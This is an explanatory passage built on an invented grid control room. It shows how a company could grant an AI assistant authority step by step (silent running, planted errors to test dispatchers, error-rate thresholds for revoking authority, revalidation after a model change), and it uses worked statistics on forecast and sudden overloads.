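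The control room in this example and all its figures are invented. Its 20 dispatchers make about 100 outage-log entries a day. They also deal with five forecast overloads a week, each with about an hour's warning, and four sudden overloads a year. The company treats these as three separate classes of task.

After engineers have tested the assistant on recorded entries, it drafts log entries for the first three months, and dispatchers approve each one. Trainers plant 60 wrong drafts to find out how carefully dispatchers check. The assistant also runs silently on every overload. By the end of the three months, it has drafted about 9,000 entries and recorded answers to 65 forecast overloads and one sudden overload.

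The assistant's log entries prove accurate, so the company lets it file them on its own, and dispatchers check a random sample of 100 a week. This gives it more authority on that one task, but doesn't allow it to advise on overloads.

Engineers find that four of the 65 silent recommendations for forecast overloads, or about 6%, wouldn't have cleared the overload. All the dispatchers then do simulator drills with and without the assistant, in which a serious error means failing to clear the overload in time. The company runs separate drills for sudden overloads. It uses simulated cases to estimate the assistant's error rate on sudden overloads, because one real case is too few.

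| | Forecast overload | Sudden overload |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong (*p*) | 6% | 20% |
| Serious error after wrong advice (*m*) | 40% | 70% |
| Serious error after right advice (*u*) | 3% | 5% |
| Serious error with the assistant, overall | 5.2% | 18% |
| Serious error without the assistant (*b*) | 8% | 15% |

The assistant helps with forecast overloads but makes sudden ones worse, because it is wrong on 20% of them and dispatchers have too little time to catch the errors.

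Even the result for forecast overloads is uncertain. With four errors in 65 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 13.5%, and at that rate the assistant would make no difference. The company therefore continues silent running for another three months. If the total is then eight errors in 130 cases, the plausible maximum falls to about 11%. Dispatchers would make serious errors in about 7% of cases at that rate, which is still better than 8%. The company now allows the assistant to advise on forecast overloads. (This calculation treats the drill results as exact, so a careful company would want a larger margin.)

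Each dispatcher must also qualify to use the advice, much as air traffic controllers qualify for a block of airspace. A dispatcher who followed every planted error gets more practice before qualifying. To stay qualified, dispatchers solve some overloads by hand every month.

#### When the assistant loses authority

The company can return the assistant to drafting log entries for approval if the weekly sample of 100 entries contains four or more errors. With a true error rate of 0.5%, this would happen by chance only about once in 11 years. If the rate rose to 5%, the rule would have a 74% chance of catching the change in the first week and a 93% chance within two weeks.

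Five overloads a week are too few for a rule based on failure rates. Instead, if the assistant makes a single recommendation that would have pushed another line past its limit, the company returns it to silent running on that class of overload until engineers find the cause. Microsoft can rely more on failure rates because its network has thousands of incidents a day.

In the eighth month, the supplier replaces the language model. Engineers first run the new version on every recorded overload. Then, for two weeks, it drafts log entries for approval, which gives about 1,400 new cases. On overloads, it runs silently for three months while the old version continues to advise. Dispatchers repeat the drills before they use the new version's advice, because they may be worse at spotting its errors than the old version's.

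#### What would have to change for sudden overloads

The assistant continues to run silently on sudden overloads, and engineers use each real case to check the simulator. The drills also need to be realistic, because dispatchers will probably catch more wrong advice in a simulator with few alarms than during a flood of them. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies about a prototype grid assistant, mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, or about 17 a minute.

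The company could try to make the assistant more accurate, or make its errors easier to catch. If a clearer display of the expected power flows cut the share of serious errors after wrong advice from 70% to 50%, the overall rate with the assistant would fall from 18% to 14%, just below the 15% without it. In drills with 20 dispatchers, a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance, so the company would need many more drills before letting the assistant advise on sudden overloads.
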